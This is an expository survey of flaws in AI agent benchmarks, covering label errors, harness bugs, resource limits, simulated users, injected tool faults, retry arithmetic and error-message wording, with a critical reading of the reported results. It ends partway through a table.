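A benchmark can still contain errors after a round of fixes. Zhu and colleagues use BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, as an example of high-quality reporting. Yet *SALUS* (2026) manually reviewed 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks and found errors in 68. A November 2025 update by BIRD's maintainers had changed 21 of these tasks but not the other 47.

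Errors in the harness can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes several that the team found in its own harness for GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent had access to a file containing the correct answer, which could have raised its score. The agent also failed every task with an Excel file because a software import was missing.

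### Memory and time limits

For agents that write and run code, the score also depends on the machine. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

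Under the strictest setting, the system immediately killed any task environment that exceeded the recommended resources, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With no resource limit, the error rate was 0.5% and the model's score was 6 points higher.

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1% but made no clear difference to the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, mostly because the agent could now use methods that need more memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and avoid the problem. The limit therefore changes which kinds of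 solution the benchmark rewards.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service running the model was slower at busy times, but they did not measure this formally.

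These limits can also distort fault-injection tests. An agent that retries failed calls takes longer, so it may hit a time limit in the perturbed run that it didn't reach in the clean one. The drop in its score would then include the effect of the time limit.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Correcting a benchmark can thus change absolute scores a lot without changing which agent looks best, unlike in the τ-bench comparison.

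The maintainers of both benchmarks have since made further repairs. Those of Yao and colleagues' benchmark released corrected tasks in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixes another 19 tasks, removes eight, and gives agents eight hours for every task. Under its version numbering, researchers must rerun their agents when the first number changes, but only need to regrade saved runs when the second changes.

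### Simulated users

The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench is also part of the environment, because what it tells the agent can change the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated user may leak information, make up facts or end the conversation early while the scoring rule stays the same. In one of the flawed tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found, the customer is supposed to ask for a certificate but cancels instead.

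In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always solved. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the differences at individual levels were larger. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and in only 39.0% on those it had solved 60% of the time. Some of these differences could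 be due to chance, since each level had only three tasks and five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty.

Among the Americans, success rates also varied by dialect, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not measure this difference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly, where people would complain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this "easy mode" inflates success rates. On their 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

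A simulator can behave unlike a person and still produce realistic success rates. When Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. But cooperative simulated users could hide the effects of broken tools. If a customer lookup fails and the simulated customer, Mei Davis, has already given her order number, the agent may not need the lookup.

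### Telling an agent's failure from a benchmark's

Kirgis and colleagues give a five-step test for deciding whether a failed run is the agent's fault:

1. Check that the benchmark marked the run as a failure. If not, stop.
2. Compare the agent's actions with the written policy. A clear violation makes it the agent's failure.
3. Compare the result with what the user asked for. If the agent ignored a central request and ambiguity cannot explain this, it is the agent's failure.
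4. Look for a fault in the benchmark. The key may contradict the policy or the data that the tools returned, or it may accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passes steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the result.

In the earlier case, the key names Mei Davis's credit card, but she has chosen another valid payment method. An agent that got her confirmation and followed her choice passes steps 2 and 3, so the benchmark is at fault. An agent that never asked her to confirm fails at step 2, even though the key is also too narrow.

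Applying these steps takes judgement. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, but only 66% of those matched the 25 flawed tasks that the researchers had identified by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and 73% of those matched. Both models found nearly all the flawed tasks, so they can draw up a useful shortlist for people to check.

The test starts with failed runs, so it can't detect passes that an agent did not earn. Running an agent that does nothing, as Zhu and colleagues did, exposes some of these. The test also doesn't check whether the machine ran out of memory. To catch such failures, researchers can run a known correct solution in the same environment under the same limits. If that solution fails too, the agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability.

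## Adding faults to a benchmark and measuring the loss

Researchers can also add faults to a benchmark and measure how far scores fall. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to existing benchmarks and tests 24 models. The paper uses "noise" for all its added faults. User noise changes what the user says, and tool noise changes what a tool returns.

### Ten kinds of noise

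Wang and colleagues chose the perturbations by annotating logs of people using agents and keeping the problems that were both common and damaging. They did not publish how often each problem occurred.

There are five kinds of user noise. In one example, an airline customer asks how many suitcases her reservation allows. She may leave out which reservation she means (ambiguous), suggest the answer could be one or three (inconsistent), repeat herself (redundant), start asking about meals and seats (topic drift), or ask whether the airline would overlook an extra bag (boundary probing).

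The five kinds of tool noise change the result of the reservation lookup:

| Tool noise | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| None | Economy class, one bag, no charged bags |
| Execution failure | An error message: service unavailable |
| Incomplete response | One bag, but no cabin class and no count of charged bags |
| Erroneous output | First class, three bags |
| Misleading signal | One bag, and a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free |
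| Redundant information | One bag, among timestamps, log numbers and other irrelevant fields |

Only the execution failure is a visible failure. The incomplete and erroneous responses are silent errors.

### Searching for harmful noise

A language model, the noise generator, rewrites the customer's messages or the tools' results before the agent reads them. Wang and colleagues leave the generator itself unchanged and search for the prompt that makes its output most harmful to a reference agent, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In symbols, the best prompt is

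θ* = argmax_θ L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

where x is the original message or tool result, θ is the generator's prompt, and G(x; θ) is the altered version. L measures how much worse the reference agent A performs, and S is 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if it is not. The search therefore looks for the most damaging prompt that leaves every task solvable. Once they have found it, the researchers freeze the prompt and use it for all models.

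The paper does not explain how the researchers determined S, so readers cannot tell whether every perturbed task was solvable. The noise is also less realistic because, although its ten categories come from real logs, the search favours the most damaging examples of each. The results are therefore closer to a stress test than to a sample of ordinary problems.

A frozen prompt also does not give every agent the same faults, because agents make different calls. Other benchmarks control the faults more tightly. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) gives each task a fixed fault plan that replays identically. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at a stated rate per tool step, using the same random seeds for each system it compares. With a per-step rate, agents that make more calls tend to encounter more faults, so an agent can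 be penalised for double-checking its work. A fixed plan avoids this, but has no effect on an agent that never calls the affected tool.

### Requiring every step to be valid

An agent may be misled by a faulty result and still reach the right outcome by luck. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues define a stricter measure of success:

success = I_task × I_1 × I_2 × … × I_T

I_task is 1 if the final outcome is correct, and I_i is 1 if step i is valid and consistent with the task. Each is 0 otherwise, so a single invalid step makes the whole run fail.

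The rule also penalises some good recoveries. Suppose the order tool returns $45.04 for Mei Davis's bottle, and the agent quotes that price, then checks it and corrects itself to $54.04. She ends up with the right price, but the run fails. Errors in judging steps also add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, it will reject about 18% of flawless 20-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). The paper does not say who or what judges the steps, or whether this rule applies to its main results, which it describes only as average task success rates.

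### The average loss of 20.8%

Wang and colleagues tested models on τ²-bench, VitaBench and a category they call Search. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. Search combines HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Search has no simulated user, so it has only tool noise. Each model attempted every task four times.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 500 search questions and a quarter of the tasks from each scenario in the other two benchmarks. According to *SEATauBench* (2026), τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, so a quarter is about 12. With four attempts at each task, the result of a single attempt changes a model's airline score by about 2 points.

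The main results, published in February 2026, have 25 entries. Eight models appear twice, once with "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before they act) and once without. Averaging all 25 entries gives:

| Benchmark and noise | Clean score | Perturbed score | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 63.6% | 41.8% | 21.8 | 66% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 63.6% | 56.5% | 7.2 | 89% |
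| VitaBench, tool noise | 41.4% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 77% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 41.4% | 33.5% | 7.9 | 81% |
| Search, tool noise | 36.4% | 29.2% | 7.3 | 80% |

Wang and colleagues report "an average accuracy drop of 20.8%". This figure fits the table only as a relative loss, because the five relative losses average about 21%, while the average drop in accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Reading 20.8% as percentage points would make the effect seem nearly twice as large as it was.

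The breakdown by benchmark matches the main results less closely. Wang and colleagues report average losses of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on Search, but the main results give about 21%, 23% and 20%, which makes τ²-bench the most affected instead of VitaBench. An overall average also combines very different losses. On τ²-bench, the loss is 11% for user noise and 34% for tool noise.

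### Which noise does the most damage

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-bench this is true of all 25 entries, with an average difference of almost 15 points. On VitaBench the difference is less than 2 points, and tool noise is more harmful for 14 entries, equally harmful for 6 and less harmful for 5.

Their explanation is that a model can use common sense to interpret a muddled request, but a tool result may be its only evidence about the world. This is plausible, but the comparison also depends on how much noise of each kind the agents received. One contradictory sentence from a customer is not obviously equivalent to one failed lookup. The paper does not report what share of tool results the generator changed.

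Execution failures were the most damaging kind of tool noise overall, with an average score of 31%. The detailed results vary by scenario. These are averages for 16 entries in each:

| Scenario | Clean | Execution failure | Incomplete response | Erroneous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (τ²-bench) | 72% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| Airline (τ²-bench) | 72% | 58% | 55% | 71% |
| Delivery (VitaBench) | 48% | 21% | 43% | 42% |
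| In-store (VitaBench) | 55% | 38% | 29% | 51% |

In the in-store tasks, incomplete responses lowered scores more than execution failures did for 13 of the 16 entries. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 59% to 41% with execution failures and to 13% with incomplete responses. A ranking of fault types by harm in one kind of task may therefore not apply to another.

The same is true of user noise. Wang and colleagues find that contradictory instructions are the most harmful and that ambiguous ones have only a limited effect. In the retail tasks, though, ambiguous instructions were the most harmful for every model, lowering GPT-4.1's score from 74.1% to 56.2%.

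They also varied when the noise occurred and found that most models did worst when it came in the middle of a run. They suggest that agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left at the end. In a sample of runs, the models' uncertainty about what to write next fell steadily in the clean setting but stayed fairly high from the middle onwards with tool noise. Another possible explanation is that the most important lookups happen mid-run. In the refund example, the agent has to identify Mei Davis before it fetches the order that contains the price. The main results are not divided by stage, so they don't show which explanation is right.

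Some of the detailed figures appear to be copying errors. Every entry for the in-store tasks with redundant information matches its clean score to the decimal place, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. GPT-3.5-turbo and two DeepSeek models have identical results in all six columns for one set of search questions. Qwen3-Max without thinking has a clean delivery score of 27.0% in the user-noise results and 47.5% in the tool-noise results, although the clean setting should be the same in both. These problems weaken the conclusions about particular kinds of noise more than the finding that scores fall.

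A later study by an overlapping group, *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), supports that broader finding. It tested two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on AgentNoiseBench, and both scored lower with noise in all six scenarios. On the retail tasks, noise also raised Qwen3-8B's average number of tool calls from 7.1 to 13.9, an increase that the success rate does not measure.

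### Does thinking help?

Wang and colleagues say that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that thinking models are less robust than other models in most scenarios. They describe thinking models that treat noise as an important clue and build elaborate arguments around it.

In four of the five comparisons in the main results, thinking models retained more of their clean scores on average than other models did, so these results do not show that thinking models are less robust. With tool noise on τ²-bench, for example, thinking models retained 69% and the others 62%. The exception was search, where thinking models retained 78% and the others 82%.

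These groups contain different models, so the eight models listed both ways give a fairer test. With tool noise on τ²-bench:

- Thinking raised the perturbed score of six models and left the other two unchanged.
- It raised retention for six and lowered it for two.
- It reduced the drop for only three.

Qwen3-Max's scores show how these results can all be true. Noise lowered its score from 57% to 34% without thinking, a drop of 23 points, and from 87% to 56% with thinking, a drop of 31 points. Thinking made the drop larger, but the score under noise was still 22 points higher with thinking than without it.

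Across the five comparisons, thinking raised retention in 24 of 40 cases, and many of the differences were tiny. This fits the claim that thinking and retention are not closely related. But someone choosing a model for unreliable tools would usually be better off with thinking on, because it tends to raise the score in both settings.

Whether thinking helps may depend on the kind of noise. *Lost in the Noise* tests models with distractions such as random documents and irrelevant chat histories, and reports that performance falls by up to 80% in leading models. These distractions are closest to AgentNoiseBench's redundant information, so the result is only weak evidence about whether thinking helps when a tool fails.

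### Drop, retention and perturbed score can disagree

Four entries from the τ²-bench tool-noise results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Model (results published February 2026) | Clean score | Perturbed score | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max with thinking | 87% | 56% | 31 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 81% | 61% | 20 | 75% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 13 | 81% |
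| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 28% | 25 | 53% |

Perturbed score, drop and retention each rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 has the highest perturbed score, while o3 has the smallest drop and the highest retention. Qwen3-Max has the largest drop, which makes it look less robust than GPT-3.5-turbo, but Qwen3-Max completes twice as many tasks under noise and has higher retention. o3's high retention is notable because o3 was the example of a reference agent that the noise was designed to hurt.

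The best model to use depends on how often faults occur. Suppose a fraction f of runs are as noisy as the test and the rest are clean. The expected score is

(1 − f) × clean score + f × perturbed score

This is 87 − 31f for Qwen3-Max, 81 − 20f for GPT-5.2, and 70 − 13f for o3. Qwen3-Max is the best choice until about 55% of runs are noisy, after which GPT-5.2 is best. Although o3 has the highest retention, it is always worse than GPT-5.2 and is better than Qwen3-Max only when more than 94% of runs are noisy.

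Drop can also increase while a model improves. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gives τ²-bench scores for the company's own model at three points:

| Training | Clean score | Score with noise | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 58.8% | 20.0 | 75% |
| After training without noise | 87.1% | 62.2% | 24.9 | 71% |
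| After training with noise | 88.2% | 67.1% | 21.1 | 76% |

Training without noise raised the clean score more than the noisy score, so both drop and retention got worse. Training with noise raised the noisy score by another 4.9 points and the clean score by only 1.1. Chen and colleagues report similar gains from training with noise. Their training noise included failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool results, much like those in AgentNoiseBench, so some of the improvement may come from practising on the types of fault in the test.

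In the LongCat report, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score of eight models without noise, 90.7%, and the second-lowest with noise, 57.3%. But the score without noise comes from an external report, so a different harness or simulated user could explain some of the 33-point drop.

### What makes a perturbed task solvable

All these measures assume that the perturbed tasks are still solvable, which depends on what else the agent can find out and which results the scorer accepts. In the suitcase example, the faulty output lists three bags instead of one. The agent could catch the mistake if a second lookup returned the right number or if another record contradicted the first. If every source listed three, a careful agent would give the same wrong answer as a careless one.

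A second source is useful only if it really contradicts the error. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SSCBench* that an order's price does not have to match the current catalogue price. If Mei Davis's order wrongly showed $45.04 and the catalogue showed $54.04, the shop might have raised the price since the order. A payment record for that order would be better evidence.

Sometimes no tool can supply the missing information, and the right response is to tell the user so. The task is then solvable only if the scorer accepts that response. τ-bench's scorer would reject it in the refund task because it lacks the required string "54.04".

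### Four ways to check solvability

The easiest way to check that a perturbed task can still be solved is to have a language model judge it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) requires a language model that did not write the perturbation to confirm that at least one path still leads to the expected outcome. Programs also check formats and run tests where the original benchmark provides them. However, the judge can approve a path that looks possible but fails when an agent tries it. When language models filtered StableToolBench's tasks for solvability, their labels sometimes differed from people's.

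Running a reference solution is stronger evidence that a task can be solved. *AgentRewind* (2026) has a reference solution for each of its 82 tasks, and every solution passes all the scoring criteria, so the tasks that no agent solved are difficult but possible. But a solution that works without a fault may not work after one, so researchers need to run it with the fault present.

They also need to know how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses nine types of fault, some temporary and some permanent. A temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so three retries would all fail 12.5% of the time, and a permanent fault never clears. Retrying alone is therefore not guaranteed to work, and each of the 30 tasks is designed with an alternative route.

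A human audit can catch problems that a program would miss, such as a perturbation that changes the meaning of the request. Audits are slow, so researchers often check only a sample, as *ToolRobustBench* (2026) does with 140 perturbed records. Even if the sample shows that invalid tasks are rare, any particular unchecked task may still be invalid. Auditors can also miss technical faults if they read a task without running it.

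The fourth approach is to check whether any agent succeeds. *SEATauBench*, which translates τ²-bench into Southeast Asian languages, counts a task as solvable if at least one of nine runs succeeds. This check can reject tasks that are solvable but hard. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, there is a 63% chance that all nine runs will fail (0.95⁹). For this reason, *SearchArt* (2026) treats a task with no successes as uncertain and sends it for further checks. *SEATauBench* manually examined the 16 translated tasks that no run solved but that agents had solved in English.

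*Drift-Bench* (2026) is stricter and keeps only tasks that at least two of three models can solve. This removes more faulty tasks, but also tasks that only the strongest model can solve. The filter checks the underlying tasks, not each perturbed version.

A success can also be misleading, as when the do-nothing agent passed tasks on τ-bench. A successful run is better evidence if someone confirms that the agent overcame the fault.

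### When a solution exists but the agent never finds it

He et al. combine two of these checks. They accept a fault only if a run with the fault present shows that an agent can find contradictory evidence before using the false information. People then review whether the evidence really contradicts that information. They accepted 120 cases based on τ-bench, 30 for each of four kinds of fault. They tested a model on a faulty case only after it had solved the clean version, which excluded tasks it could not do even without the fault.

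In one kind of fault, the agent tries to change a flight and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. In results published in October 2026, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw the reservation only afterwards, and in 57 it never looked it up.

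All 101 runs failed on solvable tasks. In 17 of them, the agent ignored evidence it already had, and in the other 84 it did not check in time. Models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not look in any of its 30.

Small details of the tools also mattered. He and colleagues compared 115 pairs of runs with and without a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again. The fault and the possible solution were the same in both conditions. Without the cue, the agent looked again in 18 runs instead of 61, and in all 18 it did so only after relying on the false report. Agents relied on that report in all 115 runs without the cue, compared with 76 with it.

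## Tools that fail with an error message

A visible failure is one that the tool reports, such as a timeout or an error code. The agent doesn't have to detect it, but it does have to choose a response. The right response depends on what caused the error and how long the cause will last.

### Retry, wait, change the call or stop

| Error | Example in the refund task | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
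| Timeout or temporary outage | `get_order_details` returns "request timed out" | Retry the same call |
| Rate limit (too many calls in a given period) | The shop's system returns code 429 | Wait, then retry the same call |
| Invalid argument | The return tool rejects an order number without its "#" | Correct the argument and call again |
| No permission | The system returns code 403 because the agent may not issue refunds | Stop, and tell Mei Davis or a member of staff |

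Of these errors, only the invalid argument is usually the agent's own mistake.

An agent cannot always tell from an error message how to respond, because a timeout may clear in a second or last all day. If the timeout clears on the next call, an agent that retries everything looks robust. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) remove this luck by deciding in advance which response each task requires. In some tasks, the original tool keeps working between random faults, so retrying can succeed. In others, they block a tool for the whole run, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In a third group, they block every route, and the agent should stop. They use this last group only for training, because the benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping.

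Benchmarks cover these errors unevenly. Chen and colleagues compare ten robustness benchmarks and training methods, of which eight include timeouts, four include rate limits and only two include authorisation errors. AgentRobustBench's runtime errors and Princeton's fault test also include visible failures.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a task needs n calls, each attempt fails independently with probability p, and the agent retries a failed call up to r times. The chance that every call eventually gets through is

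(1 − p^(r+1))^n

For ten calls that each fail with probability 0.2, this gives:

| Retries allowed per call | One call gets through | All ten get through | All ten get through in each of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Allowing up to two retries per step adds few calls, since ten steps then take at most 12.4 calls on average. It also prevents most of the task failures that the faults would otherwise cause, so a benchmark with independent faults mainly tests whether the agent or its harness retries at all.

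The last column shows pass^8 for an agent that makes no mistakes of its own. Even with two retries, this agent fails at least once in nearly half of all sets of eight runs. Pass^k therefore measures luck as well as the agent's consistency, unless a fixed fault plan gives every attempt the same faults. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, finds that outcomes vary between repeated attempts and traces many failures to agents not recovering from tool errors.

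### Outages that outlast the retries

Real failures are often not independent. Suppose all ten calls go to one service, and the service is down for the whole of 20% of runs. Each call still has a 0.2 chance of failing, but 80% of runs have no failures. Retrying does not raise that figure, because each outage lasts the whole run. The failure rate per call is therefore not enough to predict how much damage failures do or how much retrying helps.

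In an intermediate case, a call that has just failed has a 90% chance of failing again, and the ten steps are otherwise independent. One retry then raises the share of successful runs from 10.7% to only 13.7%, and a second raises it to 17.1%.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested both kinds of failure on the same 400 tasks. In one condition, a chosen tool returns an error on its first call and then works. In the other, it never works again. Three-quarters of the tasks have an alternative route around the broken tool. In the rest, the agent should stop, and the scorer counts this as a success. These are the results for five of the nine models:

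| Model (results published June 2026) | No failure | Temporary failure | Lasting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less than 2 points to temporary failures but half its score to lasting ones. Part of that loss comes from the extra work of finding another route, so useless retries don't explain all of it, though Zhu and colleagues report that agents got stuck in trial-and-error loops on the more complex tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score when no tools failed, but lost 28 points even when a single retry would have worked. It scored 75.5% in that condition when the prompt warned of possible failures, so it could recover but often didn't by default.

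*ToolMisuseBench* shows the limits of retrying by testing three simple rule-based programs instead of language models. The two that could repair calls recovered from about half of the timeouts. None of the three completed any task with a rate limit or an authorisation fault, so the results don't show whether those tasks are hard or impossible. Raising the cap on tool calls from 4 to 32 did not improve overall success.

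### Retries that repeat an action

An agent can retry a lookup without harm, but it may pay a refund twice if it retries the call. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains that after a timeout, the original call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished. Checking the order's status does not always help, because the lookup can return a record from before the change.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified in two situations. Either the agent has proof that the original call ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or the service guarantees that a repeated request will not create a second effect. Services usually offer this guarantee through an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to its request. If a second request arrives with the same key and contents, the service treats it as a repeat of the first. Mei Davis would then get one refund however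 many times the agent sent the request. The guarantee lasts only as long as the service stores the key, which is 24 hours in *RetryBench*.

If an agent has no key and finds no record of its action, retrying creates a duplicate in two of the three possible situations, and doing nothing leaves the task undone in the third. This count gives the three situations equal weight and is not an estimate of how often each occurs.

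In tests from October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the correct key in every decision. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained only one key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". When the same invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40. The models ran without reasoning and made one decision per test, so they could not check again. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment called Limbo, in which the original call took effect late. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of those cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%, but none of the 432 repeated calls that kept the original key caused a duplicate.

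Many fault-injection benchmarks leave out the risk that a call takes effect even though it returns an error. In Chen and colleagues' *Bench2Robust*, for example, a call that returns an error never runs, so retrying is always safe. *Bench2Robust* acknowledges that this is a simplification. Such a benchmark can reward an agent for retrying a refund without checking whether the first request went through.

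### How the error message changes the response

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made the same calls fail with different error texts. They used 168 situations from BFCL version 4 and five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. An agent recovered if the simulated services were in the correct state at the end of the turn. The table shows average recovery rates for five of the seven types of failure:

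| Failure (tests from September 2026) | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a general instruction | Cause and the name of the tool to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Missing argument | 86% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% |

The wording of the error message mattered little for invalid arguments, because the agents could see the mistake in their own calls, but it mattered a great deal for rate limits. Agents usually retried after a vague "Operation failed." but gave up when they learned they had hit a rate limit. The general instruction "Wait before retrying." barely helped, but recovery rose to 88% when the message named the call to repeat.

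The low scores for rate limits are partly a result of the test's design. The agents had no clock or other means of waiting, so they could not follow the instruction to wait. The simulated limit cleared immediately, so agents that ignored the instruction succeeded. Similarly, the test for missing permission expected agents to log in again. Xu and Wu note that when a message reports only a rate limit or missing permission, stopping fits the standard meaning of those errors on the web. A benchmark that counts every stop as a failure can therefore penalise sensible behaviour.

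The unhelpful messages are realistic. In a survey of 150 popular MCP servers, Xu and Wu found 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step. Twenty told the caller to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat. Of the 67 steps suggested for login and other credential errors, 62 involved changing a configuration, opening a web page or running a terminal command, none of which the tested agents could do. When the message gave the cause of an expired login, adding a terminal command to the message cut GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 75% to 6%, although the model could have logged in with one of its own tools.

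### ReliabilityBench

The experiments above change one condition at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines three in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k over a set of tasks when requests are reworded with intensity ε and tools fail with intensity λ. At ε = 0.2, the rewording includes synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of calls are faulty. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits, and the rest are partial results, stale data and changed formats.

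Gupta wrote simulated tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and used 20 tasks, five in each area. Programs check the final state of each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model writes about what went wrong. Each model did 480 runs (20 tasks × 3 levels of rewording × 2 fault levels × 2 designs × 2 repeats), for 960 across both models. Another 320 runs compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

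Rewording lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% (from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs) and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. Half the runs at each level of rewording had tool faults, so the drop comes from the rewording, but the 96.9% is not a fault-free score.

Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful type of fault. The numbers behind this are small:

| Fault | Success rate | Failed runs out of 80 |
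|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Partial results only | 97.5% | 2 |
| Mixed faults | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as one failure to five would still occur about 20% of the time. Gupta observed agents abandoning tasks after a rate-limit error, which fits Xu and Wu's results. But *Bench2Robust* (Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports a different ranking. A small model, Qwen3-4B, passed 15.2% of tasks with rate limits, 12.4% with timeouts and 6.2% with server errors. Rate limits were the least harmful of the paper's six visible failures. Which error does the most damage probably depends on the model, the wording of the message and whether the limit clears on the next call.

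The comparison of agent designs has the same problem. With the original requests, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 77. With the heavier rewording, ReAct succeeded in 72 and Reflexion in 69. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). All these differences favour ReAct, the simpler design, but they are weak evidence that simpler agents cope better with faults, because they are small enough to be chance and come from repeated runs of the same 20 tasks.

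The results also come from two models released in 2024, on short tasks that one author designed and that the agents nearly always completed. They support the narrow finding that these agents were sensitive to rewording. But the experiments included no production systems, so they don't support Gupta's advice to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The surface is a useful idea, but six combinations of rewording and faults at a single value of k are too few to show its shape.

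### Random rejections and the failure rate

A simpler approach is to reject tool calls at random. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this at rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The agent must fill gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable, while satisfying several constraints. They tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the course tasks. Its scores fell at a rate of 0.1 and fell further at 0.3, especially in tasks with many gaps and many misleading options.

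This model took an average of 156 steps per task across the benchmark. If each step is a tool call, a rate of 0.1 means about 16 rejections in a typical run, so an agent that never retried would almost always fail. Yang and colleagues present the results as heat maps without overall scores. Each cell shows the result of a single task, because the 54 course tasks include only one for each combination of gaps and misleading options. The overall decline is therefore more trustworthy than any pattern within the maps.

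*Bench2Robust* provides overall scores for a wider range of failure rates. Qwen3-4B passed about 64% of 402 shop tasks in the clean setting. Chen and colleagues then varied the share of faulty calls, with at most five random faults per run:

| Share of calls with a fault | Tasks passed |
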